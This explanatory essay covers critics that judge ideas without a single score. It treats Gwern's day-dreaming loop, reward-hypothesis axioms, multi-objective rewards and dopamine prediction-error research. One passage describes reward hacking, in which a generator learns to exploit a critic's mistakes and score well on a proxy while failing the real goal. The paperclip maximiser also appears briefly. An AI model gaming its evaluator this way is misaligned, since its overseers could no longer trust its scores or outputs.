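# Non-numerical critics in neural systems and the evaluation of novelty and usefulness without a fixed objective

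## What a critic does, and what it means for one not to give a number

People and programs that produce ideas usually generate candidates, evaluate them, keep a few and repeat. In a machine, the part that generates candidates is called the generator, and the part that evaluates them is called the critic. In most machine learning, the critic returns one number, and training adjusts the generator to raise that number. But a critic can also return several numbers, rank candidates, accept or reject them, or describe in words what is wrong with them. These other kinds of critic matter most when nobody can say beforehand what a good result would look like, as is normal in research and the arts.

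### The day-dreaming loop

In 2025 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, asked why large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) knew so much and discovered so little. People go on thinking when they have no task, and now and then an idea surfaces that has nothing to do with what they were doing. A language model computes only when somebody sends it a prompt. Gwern's suggested remedy is a background process, the "day-dreaming loop", with four steps:

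1. Draw two concepts at random from a store of facts.
2. Ask a generator model for a non-obvious link between them, such as an analogy or a research question.
3. Pass the result to a critic model, which filters out whatever has no value.
4. Put the survivors back into the store, where later draws can combine them with something else.

The fourth step is why pairs are enough. It lets an idea with three ingredients arise in two rounds, provided that some pair inside it was interesting enough to survive on its own. It also keeps the search from running out of new pairs. A store of 10,000 concepts contains about 50 million pairs, and every survivor adds another 10,000. Almost all of these pairs are worthless, though, and Gwern guessed from the human case that the search might make a model up to twenty times as expensive to use. Whether the search is worth the expense depends on the critic. Gwern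 saw reason for optimism because judging is often easier than making. Most people, for example, can laugh at a pun they could never have thought of.

Psychologists had described human creativity in similar terms long before. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018), in *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, trace one such theory to 1960: a creative person generates many ideas "blindly" and then retains the best. "Blindly" means that an idea's usefulness does not make anyone more likely to generate it. Opponents replied that people are never that blind, because what they already know steers them towards promising attempts. Despite this dispute, Lamb and colleagues find the loop of generating and selecting ideas in most theories of the creative process. Gwern's random draw is close to blind, so it relies mostly on the critic to find good ideas. *ReMIND* (2026) describes a system of roughly this kind,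 in which one module "dreams" up unconventional combinations and another judges them for consistency and picks out the new ideas. The system produced ideas that were both novel and coherent, but good ones appeared in only some of the runs.

Gwern started from the premise that no language model had made a genuine breakthrough, but that premise became outdated in 2026. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

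A machine that can prove almost anything provable still needs some way to pick what is worth proving. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, a person did a good part of the choosing. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the mathematics and steered the work towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Two months earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists (2026) had accepted that AI can solve major problems but insisted that solving them is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. They feared a flood of statements certified true or false that would not lead to new ideas.

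### Actor, critic and value

The word "critic" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a single number, called a reward, and the program's only task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Many such programs have two parts, an actor and a critic. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes the actor as the policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, and the critic as the value function.

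"Value" is a technical term here. The value of a situation $s$ is the total reward that the program can expect from that point on:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

The $r$'s are the rewards still to come, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A chess position can have a high value even though the win is thirty moves away. After each move, the critic compares what it expected before with what it expects now:

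$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s'$ is the new situation. Suppose that a win brings a reward of 1, everything else brings 0, and $\gamma$ is 1. The critic puts the position at 0.5 before a move and at 0.7 after the opponent's reply. No reward has arrived yet, so $\delta$ is 0.2, and things have gone better than expected. The actor becomes likelier to play that move in that position, and the critic shifts its earlier estimate a little way up, say from 0.5 to 0.52. The single number $\delta$ drives the learning in both parts.

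This kind of critic only makes forecasts. The rules of chess determine what counts as winning, and later games correct the critic's forecasts if they are wrong. Gwern's critic has no such rules to define success. A reward showing that a link between two concepts was worth finding either never arrives or arrives years later, after somebody has tried the idea. In this wider sense of the word, the critic may be the only standard the system has, and its mistakes go back into the store along with its successes.

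### New and useful

A critic of ideas can look for the two conditions in the "standard definition" of creativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), most psychologists who define creativity say that a creative product is both new and valuable in some way. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, who explored the definition's origins in 2012, worded the conditions as originality and effectiveness. Novelty alone isn't enough, since a random string of letters is new. Kant remarked in 1790 that there can be "original nonsense".

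Philosophers have attacked the second condition by pointing out that a new and ingenious method of torture can seem creative without being good. Berys Gaut answers that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reply with the example of a torture device so badly designed that it kills the victim at once. It fails even as torture, but they would still call it creative. Anyone who builds a critic faces a similar problem, because usefulness cannot be judged until someone specifies the purpose. A critic that accepts only ideas already proven useful will also reject those whose first version failed but whose second would have worked.

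The first condition is ambiguous, and the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished two senses of it. An idea is *psychologically* creative if it is new to the person who has it, and *historically* creative if nobody has had it before. Newton's calculus would have been psychologically creative even if Leibniz had invented it earlier, so long as Newton didn't know. Anything new in history is also new to its creator, but the reverse is often false. The difference matters for a day-dreaming loop because an idea missing from its store may have been published fifty years ago. A critic that compares candidates only with the system's own archive, its record of earlier finds, measures psychological novelty. Strictly speaking, no critic can establish historical novelty, since no record holds everything that anyone has thought. The best available substitute is a search of the published literature.

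### The forms a verdict can take

Suppose the loop draws "road salt" and "tree rings", and the generator proposes measuring the sodium in the rings of roadside trees to work out how much salt a town spread each winter before it kept records. Here is how five critics might judge this invented idea.

| Form of verdict | Verdict on the tree-ring idea |
|---|---|
| One number | 6 out of 10 |
| Several values | Novelty 5, coherence 8, usefulness 4 |
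| Comparison | Better than estimating the salt from rust on old bridges |
| Accept or reject | Accept |
| Text | Sodium can move through living wood, so one ring may mix several winters. Try the method first on a street whose salting records survive. |

A single score, such as a 6, gives a generator almost no information about what to change. Three separate scores at least show where the idea is weak. A comparison needs no scale, which is useful when nobody knows what a 6 would mean, but it still ranks one idea above the other when both are bad. An accept-or-reject decision is the crudest output, but the loop eventually needs one because it must either store an idea or drop it. Only a written verdict includes a way to fix the idea. It is also the hardest to train on, because the usual training methods adjust a network's parameters to increase one quantity, which a sentence doesn't provide.

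A program can store "accept" as 1 and "reject" as 0, but the verdict still carries no information about degree, because every accepted idea gets the same 1. Real critics also mix numerical and non-numerical output. In Gwern's sample prompt, the critic has to give scores from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness, along with a brief justification in words. The prompt includes no rule for turning these into a decision.

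Many such rules involve *scalarisation*, which means turning a richer verdict into one number. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, noting that psychologists widely accept the two-part definition but have had trouble turning it into a scoring rule. The choice of rule matters because the definition requires both novelty and usefulness, and an ordinary average lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. For example, if one idea scores 9 for novelty and 1 for usefulness, and another scores 5 for both, an ordinary average gives each of them 5. The geometric mean, here the square root of the two scores multiplied together, gives the first idea 3 and the second 5.

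Scalarisation can also happen after the critic has given its verdict. *Towards a Science Exocortex* (2024) describes a design for automated idea generation in which a language model ranks scientific ideas and the system converts the ranking into a numerical signal that helps select which region of ideas to explore next. It is therefore worth checking whether a system later turns the output of a supposedly non-numerical critic into a number.

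### No number and no fixed objective

Whether a critic's verdict is a number is separate from whether the objective is fixed. A fixed objective is a standard of success that someone states before the search begins and that the search's results don't change. The two are easy to confuse because a familiar example, a program that plays chess for reward, has both a numerical verdict and a fixed objective.

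Whether a critic gives a number is independent of whether its objective is fixed. Novelty search scores each candidate by its difference from earlier ones, so it uses a number without a fixed objective. The same candidate can score high at first and low later, if the search has found a dozen like it in the meantime. If a customer asks a flight-booking program for an aisle seat to Lisbon on Tuesday morning, a critic might write, "The day and the destination are right, but this is a window seat." This verdict contains no score, even though the objective was fixed before the program started.

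The rule "be different from what came before" is itself fixed, but the outcomes that satisfy it change with every find, and nobody could have described them at the start. Similarly, in Gwern's loop, a pair of concepts that was dull when the critic first evaluated it may deserve a second look later, because the rest of the store has changed.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involves both kinds of standard. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct and said they looked forward to work that would help explain its new ideas. They accepted the proof, without scoring it, against a statement that experts had vetted beforehand. There is no such statement for judging how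 much the proof adds to mathematical understanding. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued in one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, changes over time.

Any critic, numerical or not, raises the problem of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants) while failing at the real goal or harming it. A generator that tries millions of candidates against one critic will tend to find the critic's mistakes as well as good ideas. Gwern called the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and wondered whether candidates that passed the critic would need outside review before entering the store.

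The Lean and Mathlib communities took similar precautions with a critic that only accepts or rejects. They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly the intended statement. They ran the proof checkers on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Two of those checkers have a mathematical guarantee, assuming set theory, that they accept no false proof. A critic of research ideas can't use most of these defences, because nobody has a formal statement of "interesting" to check an idea against.

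## When a single number can express a goal, and when it cannot

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected total of one number that a learner receives over time. If the hypothesis is true, the designer of an idea-generating system can in principle replace any ranking or written comment with a reward and lose nothing.

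Whether Sutton's hypothesis is true depends on what a goal is. Theorists have mostly treated a goal as a set of preferences among outcomes, so they ask mathematically which preferences a single number can represent.

### From preferences to rewards

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered an older form of the question in the 1940s. They imagined a person choosing between *lotteries*, gambles that yield each possible outcome with some probability, and they laid down four axioms:

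1. *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
3. *Independence*: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
4. *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

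They proved that preferences obey these axioms if and only if some *utility function* assigns each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

The numbers come from preferences between gambles. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, describe the usual construction, which gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Suppose an immunologist's best outcome is a vaccine, the worst is no result, and a diagnostic test lies in between. If she is indifferent between getting the test for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of the vaccine and otherwise nothing, the test has a utility of 0.3.

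A utility function of this kind gives one number to a whole history of events, while rewards have to arrive step by step and are added together. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a function can be broken down into *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step.

They had to make some assumptions about what Sutton's sentence means. They define a goal as a preference relation on lotteries over finite histories of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if, from some point in time onwards, it always produces the preferred lottery over histories. This definition already excludes a few goals. A designer might want a program to be disposed to behave a certain way in a situation it never encounters, but two policies that differ only in that situation produce identical histories, so neither can be better under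 this definition.

Under these assumptions, a Markov reward captures the preferences exactly when they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, called *temporal γ-indifference*. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean. When all five axioms hold, the utility of a history has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is the first step, $h$ is everything that comes after it, and $r(t)$ is the reward for the step. The discount $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from one kind of step to another. The fifth axiom is easiest to grasp through what this formula rules out. If two histories start with the same step, that step can shrink the difference between their continuations or wipe it out. It can't reverse it, and it has to scale every such difference by the same factor.

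Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already shown what follows from a weaker-sounding condition, *memorylessness*, which means that what has happened so far doesn't affect which continuation is better. It yields a reward for each step and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. This is more general than a plain sum of rewards, which requires a stronger axiom, *additivity*. One consequence of additivity is that a better first half followed by a better second half always makes a better whole.

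That condition can fail, even though it sounds obvious. Suppose a hasty excavation yields finds worth 2 but damages the site, halving the worth of everything dug up later. A careful excavation yields 1 and does no damage. On its own, the hasty dig is better. Suppose also that a rich second season (worth 4) follows the hasty dig and a slightly poorer one (worth 3.5) follows the careful dig. The hasty sequence totals 2 + 2 = 4 and the careful one 1 + 3.5 = 4.5, so combining the better dig with the better season gives the lower total. These preferences are memoryless, because the rich season is better than the poorer one after either dig, but no plain sum of rewards represents them.

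### Goals that break an axiom

Each axiom excludes some goals. Transitivity excludes circular ones, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The other exclusions are less obviously desirable.

Some ordinary budget limits violate independence. Suppose a funder wants the highest expected payoff with an expected cost of at most 1. Project A has a payoff of 1 and a cost of 1, while project B has a payoff of 4 and a cost of 2. The funder has to choose A, since B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen project goes ahead. B's expected cost falls to 1, which is within the limit, and its expected payoff of 2 beats A's 0.5, so the funder switches to B. This switch violates independence because the same coin toss applies to both projects. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained decision processes, in which a program maximises one reward while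 keeping the expected total of another within bounds.

### Two ideas that cannot be compared

Completeness requires that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt that every goal meets this requirement. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may be incomparable, such as happiness and justice, and ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale.

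Two things that nobody can rank are not necessarily equal, as philosophers show with the small-improvement argument. Suppose a critic compares the earlier idea of measuring road salt in tree rings with a new proof of an old theorem and can't say that either is better. If this is a tie, both deserve the same score, say 6. Somebody then improves the tree-ring method slightly, so that it needs one sample per tree instead of two. The improved method is plainly better than the original, so it has to score above 6, which puts it ahead of the proof. But the critic still can't choose between the improved method and the proof. So the original method and the proof were not tied, and neither was better. Of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so no assignment of scores can reproduce this critic's judgement.

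Such a critic can still be consistent. Suppose it rates ideas for practical use and for depth, and counts one idea as better than another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The tree-ring method scores 8 for use and 3 for depth, the improved version 9 and 3, and the proof 3 and 8. The improved version is better than the original, and the proof is neither better nor worse than either.

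There are two good objections. The first is that the critic may only lack the information needed to determine which idea is better, in which case the goal itself is complete. The second draws on Chang's own remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length or mass. The ideas may become comparable once somebody specifies a respect, such as which would save the roads department more money, but nobody has specified one in a day-dreaming loop.

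When nobody has a reason to prefer one of two ideas, a critic that must return a number will still score one higher, for example 6.1 against 6.0. Training will then push the generator towards the kind of idea that scored higher.

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory that doesn't assume a person can rank every pair of options. The numbers it assigns to options agree with every preference the person has, but they also rank pairs the person left unranked, so nobody can recover the preferences from the numbers alone. Abel and colleagues ask designers to know what they give up when they express a goal as a reward, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't conclude that researchers should abandon rewards.

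### When one aim has absolute priority

Continuity fails when no amount of one good makes up for any loss of another. For example, a laboratory may want promising experiments but refuse any added chance of releasing a dangerous pathogen. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) expresses this as an axiom called "Safety First", under which some outcome is so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery without it.

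An example with three outcomes shows how this breaks continuity. A promising experiment is preferred to a dull one, and a dull one to a release. Continuity requires some gamble between the promising experiment and the release to be exactly as good as the dull experiment. But a gamble with any chance of a release is worse than the dull experiment, and a gamble with no chance of one is better, so no probability makes the two equally good.

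A large penalty doesn't rule out every risk of a release. Suppose the promising experiment has a utility of 1, the dull one 0 and a release minus one million. With a one-in-ten-million chance of a release, the promising experiment still has an expected utility of about 0.9, so it ranks above the dull one. For any finite penalty $M$, the promising experiment ranks higher whenever the chance of a release is below $1/(M+1)$. Raising the penalty to a billion only lowers that threshold.

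The repair is a second number. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences which satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, always have a utility made of a list of numbers. One compares two such lists *lexicographically*, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open. Shakerinava and colleagues show that with one infinitely bad outcome, and continuity among the safe ones, two numbers are enough:

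$$u(\text{safe outcome}) = (0,\ u'), \qquad u(\text{disaster}) = (-1,\ 0)$$

Here $u'$ is an ordinary utility. In a lottery, the expected value of the first number is minus the probability of disaster, and the second matters only when options are equally safe. With memorylessness added, the same scheme works step by step. In one example, a program turns down a large reward because the route to it is riskier. From another starting point, both routes are equally risky, and the program chooses the large reward.

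Problems with strict priorities give up continuity, but if the discounts are below 1, they still have a best policy that is the same for every starting point and never needs to randomise. Constrained problems guarantee neither property. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which strict priorities satisfy but constraints violate.

Strict priority is a harsh rule. A critic that ranked research ideas by their probability of being true, and used interest only to break exact ties, would fill its archive with platitudes. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that aims which allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice, and note that a simpler scalar reward may suffice for a specific task in a known, fixed environment. For instance, if the smallest avoidable risk in the laboratory is one in a thousand, a penalty of 1,000 is enough for the dull experiment to score higher.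 But no single number can express the priority for every environment at once.

### Why novelty needs a memory

Novelty causes trouble with the fifth axiom. Suppose that idea X is worth 1 the first time a generator proposes it and nothing after that, and that idea Y is worth 0.6 on the same terms. Proposing X twice is worth 1 in total, and proposing X and then Y is worth 1.6. Putting both histories into the formula for Markov rewards, with $r(X) = 1$, gives

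$$1 = 1 + \gamma(X) \cdot 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.6 = 1 + \gamma(X) \cdot 0.6$$

The first equation requires $\gamma(X)$ to be 0, and the second requires it to be 1. A discount can make the second X worthless only by making everything else after X worthless too. Memorylessness also fails, because X is the better proposal at the start but Y is better after X.

The difficulty also arises outside the evaluation of ideas. Bowling and colleagues find it in a small problem where the only acceptable policies take different actions in two situations, so the right action in one depends on the action in the other. It also arises when a program's goal penalizes variance in its total. For example, a program may receive 0 or 1 at random and then choose 0 or 1 to add to it. If the penalty is large enough, the program has to remember the number it received and choose the other one, so that the total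 is always 1.

Memory is also the cure. With von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms alone, one can define the reward for a step $t$ after a history $h$ as the utility it adds:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

The first X then earns 1 and the second earns 0, as they should. This reward depends on the whole past, so it isn't Markov. But if the designer includes the relevant part of the past in the present situation, the reward can depend on the present alone. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest this kind of change for goals that depend on history, and Bowling and colleagues suggest something similar. For a generator of ideas, the situation would include the archive. The reward is then a fixed function of the archive and the new idea, even though the score of any particular idea changes as the archive grows.

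Bowling and colleagues point out that a program or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on a complete history. Including the history also greatly increases the number of possible situations. If each of the 50 million pairs in Gwern's store is either tried or untried, there are $2^{50{,}000{,}000}$ possible archives, a number with about 15 million digits. Reinforcement learning improves its estimates by revisiting situations, but an archive that only grows never returns to an earlier state within a run. The critic therefore has to estimate each new archive's value from similar archives.

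Someone also has to decide when two ideas are the same. Exact duplicates are easy to catch, but a generator could collect the reward for X again by rewording it. If the aim is historical novelty, the state has to include the published literature, which other people keep adding to.

### Is reward enough?

The best-known dispute about scalar rewards is over the claim in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. The paper, which Sutton co-wrote, explicitly separates this claim from the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals a reward can express. Its own hypothesis is about the abilities that would emerge in a program that pursued almost any reward in a rich enough world.

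A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, needs perception to find nuts, memory to recall where it hid them and some social skill to keep others from stealing them. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected could lead a program to study tides, invent tools and start a company to collect pebbles. "Reward is enough" gives AlphaZero as its main evidence. The program received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing before the end, and it discovered new opening sequences.

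Silver and colleagues also defended using a single number to express a goal. They wrote that it can represent weighted combinations of aims and different attitudes to risk, and that human feedback can supply it for fuzzy goals such as "I'll know it when I see it". They regarded learning with several objectives as a special case whose solutions don't usually generalise.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reversed that last point by arguing that a single reward is a list with one entry, so methods for lists of rewards also work for single rewards, but not the other way round. They also objected that maximising a weighted sum can rule out good compromises. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two aims. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme options always gets at least 5 and the compromise gets 4, so the compromise never has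 the highest weighted sum, even if everybody prefers it.

This example counts against weighted sums more than against single numbers. Multiplying the two scores, as the geometric mean does, picks the compromise. But when the scores build up over many steps, the product of the two totals isn't a sum of rewards for single steps, so the program has to keep the running totals in its state. This is the same fix as for novelty, but much less demanding. Lexicographic priorities, which Vamplew and colleagues also discuss, are a stronger case against single numbers, because no single-number formula can represent them in general.

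Silver and colleagues could reasonably reply that a program with one external reward can develop further signals of its own, much as evolution, which selects for reproduction, produced animals that feel hunger and thirst. Vamplew and colleagues grant that this could happen in a machine, but answer that the program would have to modify its own internal structure, and that designers who can specify several rewards directly have no reason to wait for it. A program that learns about each aim separately can also adapt almost immediately when people change their minds about the trade-off, which is hard for a program that has only seen the combined score.

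The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A program might become highly intelligent by collecting pebbles even if pebbles are nobody's goal, so Silver and colleagues could be right even if some goals can't be expressed by any reward. For a critic of ideas, however, the question is whether the reward represents what people want from the ideas, and here Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger argument. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. Even with several rewards, though, the loop must either keep or drop an idea, and if the rule that decides satisfies all five axioms, a single reward could have done the same job.

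### A number nobody can write down

Designers who find rewards too narrow have many alternatives. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 formal ways of stating an objective. They counted one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The 17 include *linear temporal logic*, in which the objective is a statement such as "eventually reach the door and never touch the wall", and *reward machines*, which give rewards that depend on a small built-in memory. Each of these two can express a task that the other can't. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no existing method can optimise the most expressive of the 17 in general. All 17 rank every pair of policies, so none can treat two policies as incomparable.

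*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that expressive power is only one thing to ask about a goal. Another is whether anybody can write the goal down. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give an easy case in which the reward hypothesis is true. If the goal is for a program to follow one particular policy, with a definite action for each situation, then a reward of +1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for any other expresses the goal perfectly. But a designer who can write this reward already knows what to do in every situation. Similarly, a reward of 1 for printing the proof of a theorem and 0 for printing anything else perfectly expresses the goal of finding the proof, but only someone who already has the proof can write that reward.

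Bowling and colleagues provide a method for constructing a reward from preferences. It sorts the possible steps, along with each step taken twice, from worst to best, and then searches for the break-even gambles that turn the order into numbers. The method is efficient in the technical sense, but with one step for each of the 50 million pairs in Gwern's store, the sorting alone would take more than two billion comparisons. It also works only for preferences that satisfy all five axioms, and a taste for novelty doesn't satisfy them unless the archive is part of the state.

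Vamplew and colleagues make the same point about the squirrel. Describing its behaviour as maximising a reward called "survival" does not help an engineer build that reward into a machine. Human feedback of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind avoids the need for a formula, but it requires either a person to judge each result or a model trained to predict that person's judgement.

All these theorems also assume that somebody already has preferences over every history that could occur. In that sense they assume a fixed objective, even when they don't express it as a single number. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses the five axioms to distinguish open-ended evolution from the pursuit of a fixed objective. In a search for new ideas, some of the histories contain discoveries that nobody has yet imagined. To give such a discovery a utility,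 someone would have to decide beforehand whether it is worth more than, for example, a 40% chance of another unimagined discovery.

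## Critics with several values at once, in brains and in machines

A critic can postpone the choice of a single scale by returning several values and keeping them apart. Mathematicians call such a list of values a *vector*. Learning from a vector is no harder than learning from one number, because each entry can have its own reward and its own prediction error:

$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s)$$

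Entry 1 might stand for novelty and entry 2 for usefulness. Suppose a line of research keeps producing useful results but nothing new. The forecast for novelty falls while the forecast for usefulness stays the same. A critic with only a combined forecast would show a moderate decline, but not that the decline came from novelty.

Acting on a vector is harder, because some rule must turn the list into a single decision.

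### Four ideas and four rules

Suppose the loop has produced four more ways to work out how much salt a town used to spread on its roads, and a critic has scored each one out of 10.

| Source of evidence | Novelty | Usefulness | Sum | Product | Novelty, if usefulness is at least 4 | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt stains on boots in the town museum | 10 | 3 | 13 | 30 | Rejected | No |
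| Layers of mud in a roadside pond | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 6 | No |
| Rust on old bridges | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 7 | No |
| Interviews with retired plough drivers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 | Yes, by the mud |

The boots have the highest sum, because their novelty makes up for how little they would reveal about salt. If the scores are multiplied instead, the mud ranks first. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed such a product, with surprise as a third factor, so an idea that scores zero on any factor doesn't count as creative. With two factors, the product ranks ideas in the same order as the geometric mean.

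A critic can also set a minimum standard for usefulness and pick the most novel idea that meets it. The choice depends heavily on the standard. With a standard of 3 the critic picks the boots, with 4 the rust, and with 5 the mud. This rule can also pick an idea, such as the rust, that no weighted sum would rank first.

The critic that left the tree-ring method and the proof unranked used *Pareto dominance*. One idea dominates another only if it is no worse on any criterion and better on at least one. Here the mud idea dominates the interview idea, and the other three ideas remain in no particular order. The rule uses only the order of the scores on each criterion, so nobody has to decide whether a 6 for novelty is worth as much as a 6 for usefulness.

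Pareto dominance becomes rare as the number of criteria grows. If the scores are random and independent, the chance that one of two ideas dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two criteria, but only 1 in 512 with ten. Dominance is therefore useful for clearing out an archive, but a loop that can test only one idea needs another rule to pick it.

Designers often start with several values but end with one. Chávez-Autor (2025), in *Artificial Creativity*, defines novelty as distance from a baseline, usefulness as utility for the task, and diversity as the spread of results across runs. Yet the proposed critic gives each candidate a single score between 0 and 1. The difference between expected and actual scores then controls how widely the generator searches. The proposal includes no experimental results.

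### Dopamine as a single prediction error

Animals want food, water, warmth and safety, but they can usually pursue only one at a time. Certain neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine across much of the forebrain. In the classical theory of dopamine, these neurons' short bursts and pauses signal a single number that guides the learning behind all such choices. This number is the same error $\delta$ that trains a chess program, which is the reward plus the discounted new forecast, minus the old forecast.

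Suppose a red light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice, worth 1, always follows. Take $\gamma$ to be 1. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. After training, the light raises the forecast from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 occurs at the light instead. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Dopamine neurons behave roughly this way: they fire at the unexpected juice before training and at the light afterward, and they pause when the expected juice doesn't come.

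A single signal also seemed to suit both the task and the anatomy. An animal needs something like a common currency to compare water with food. A fairly small number of dopamine neurons branch over large areas, which looks more like a broadcast than separate messages to different targets.

### Richer dopamine signals

In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported evidence that dopamine neurons carry information about the whole range of possible rewards. In their theory, distributional reinforcement learning, different channels learn different forecasts because they weight good and bad surprises differently. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A channel that weights both kinds of surprise equally settles on a forecast of 5. An optimistic channel that gives good surprises three times the weight settles on 7.5, because a good surprise of 2.5, counted three times, balances a bad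 surprise of 7.5. A pessimistic channel with the opposite weights settles on 2.5. If the reward is always 5, all three settle on 5. Together, the forecasts therefore distinguish a certain 5 from a gamble, which a forecast of the average can't do.

*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* lists three findings about dopamine neurons. The neurons differ in how large a reward must be before they respond to it as better than expected. They also differ in how strongly they weight good and bad surprises, and those that need a larger reward tend to give more relative weight to good surprises. Researchers can also reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* describes the same kind of diversity in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, including differences in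 how fast they learn from good and bad surprises.

All these channels predict the same reward, so together they form a vector of estimates of one quantity. A second theory splits the prediction error by feature. Researchers recorded dopamine neurons in mice running through a virtual maze. Towers appeared on the left and right, and the side with more towers led to a reward. On the way, some neurons responded to the mouse's position, others to its angle of view and others to towers on one side. At the end, almost all responded to the reward.

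The feature-specific model explains this by treating value as a weighted sum of features, $V = \sum_i w_i \phi_i$. Each channel computes an error from its own feature:

$$\delta_i = \frac{r}{N} + w_i\left(\gamma \phi_i' - \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the feature's present level, $\phi_i'$ its next level, $w_i$ its weight and $N$ the number of channels. Every channel receives a share of the reward, so the responses at the end look alike. The channels' errors add up to the classical $\delta$.

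The model also predicts that a neuron responding to towers on the left should respond more when the left already has more towers, because another tower there then makes a correct choice more likely. The recordings fit this prediction. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports a dopamine signal specific to visual features, which is consistent with the model, but notes that the signal could instead come from the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain.

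Since the feature-specific errors add up to the classical one, they don't show that the brain pursues several goals. *Identity* errors are a stronger challenge to the idea of a pure reward signal. According to *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, dopamine neurons in rats and humans also respond when a reward differs from the expected one but has equal value. If an animal expects one flavour of drink and gets another that it likes just as much, the classical error is zero, but information about the flavour is still useful because the animal may later tire of one flavour and need to choose differently.

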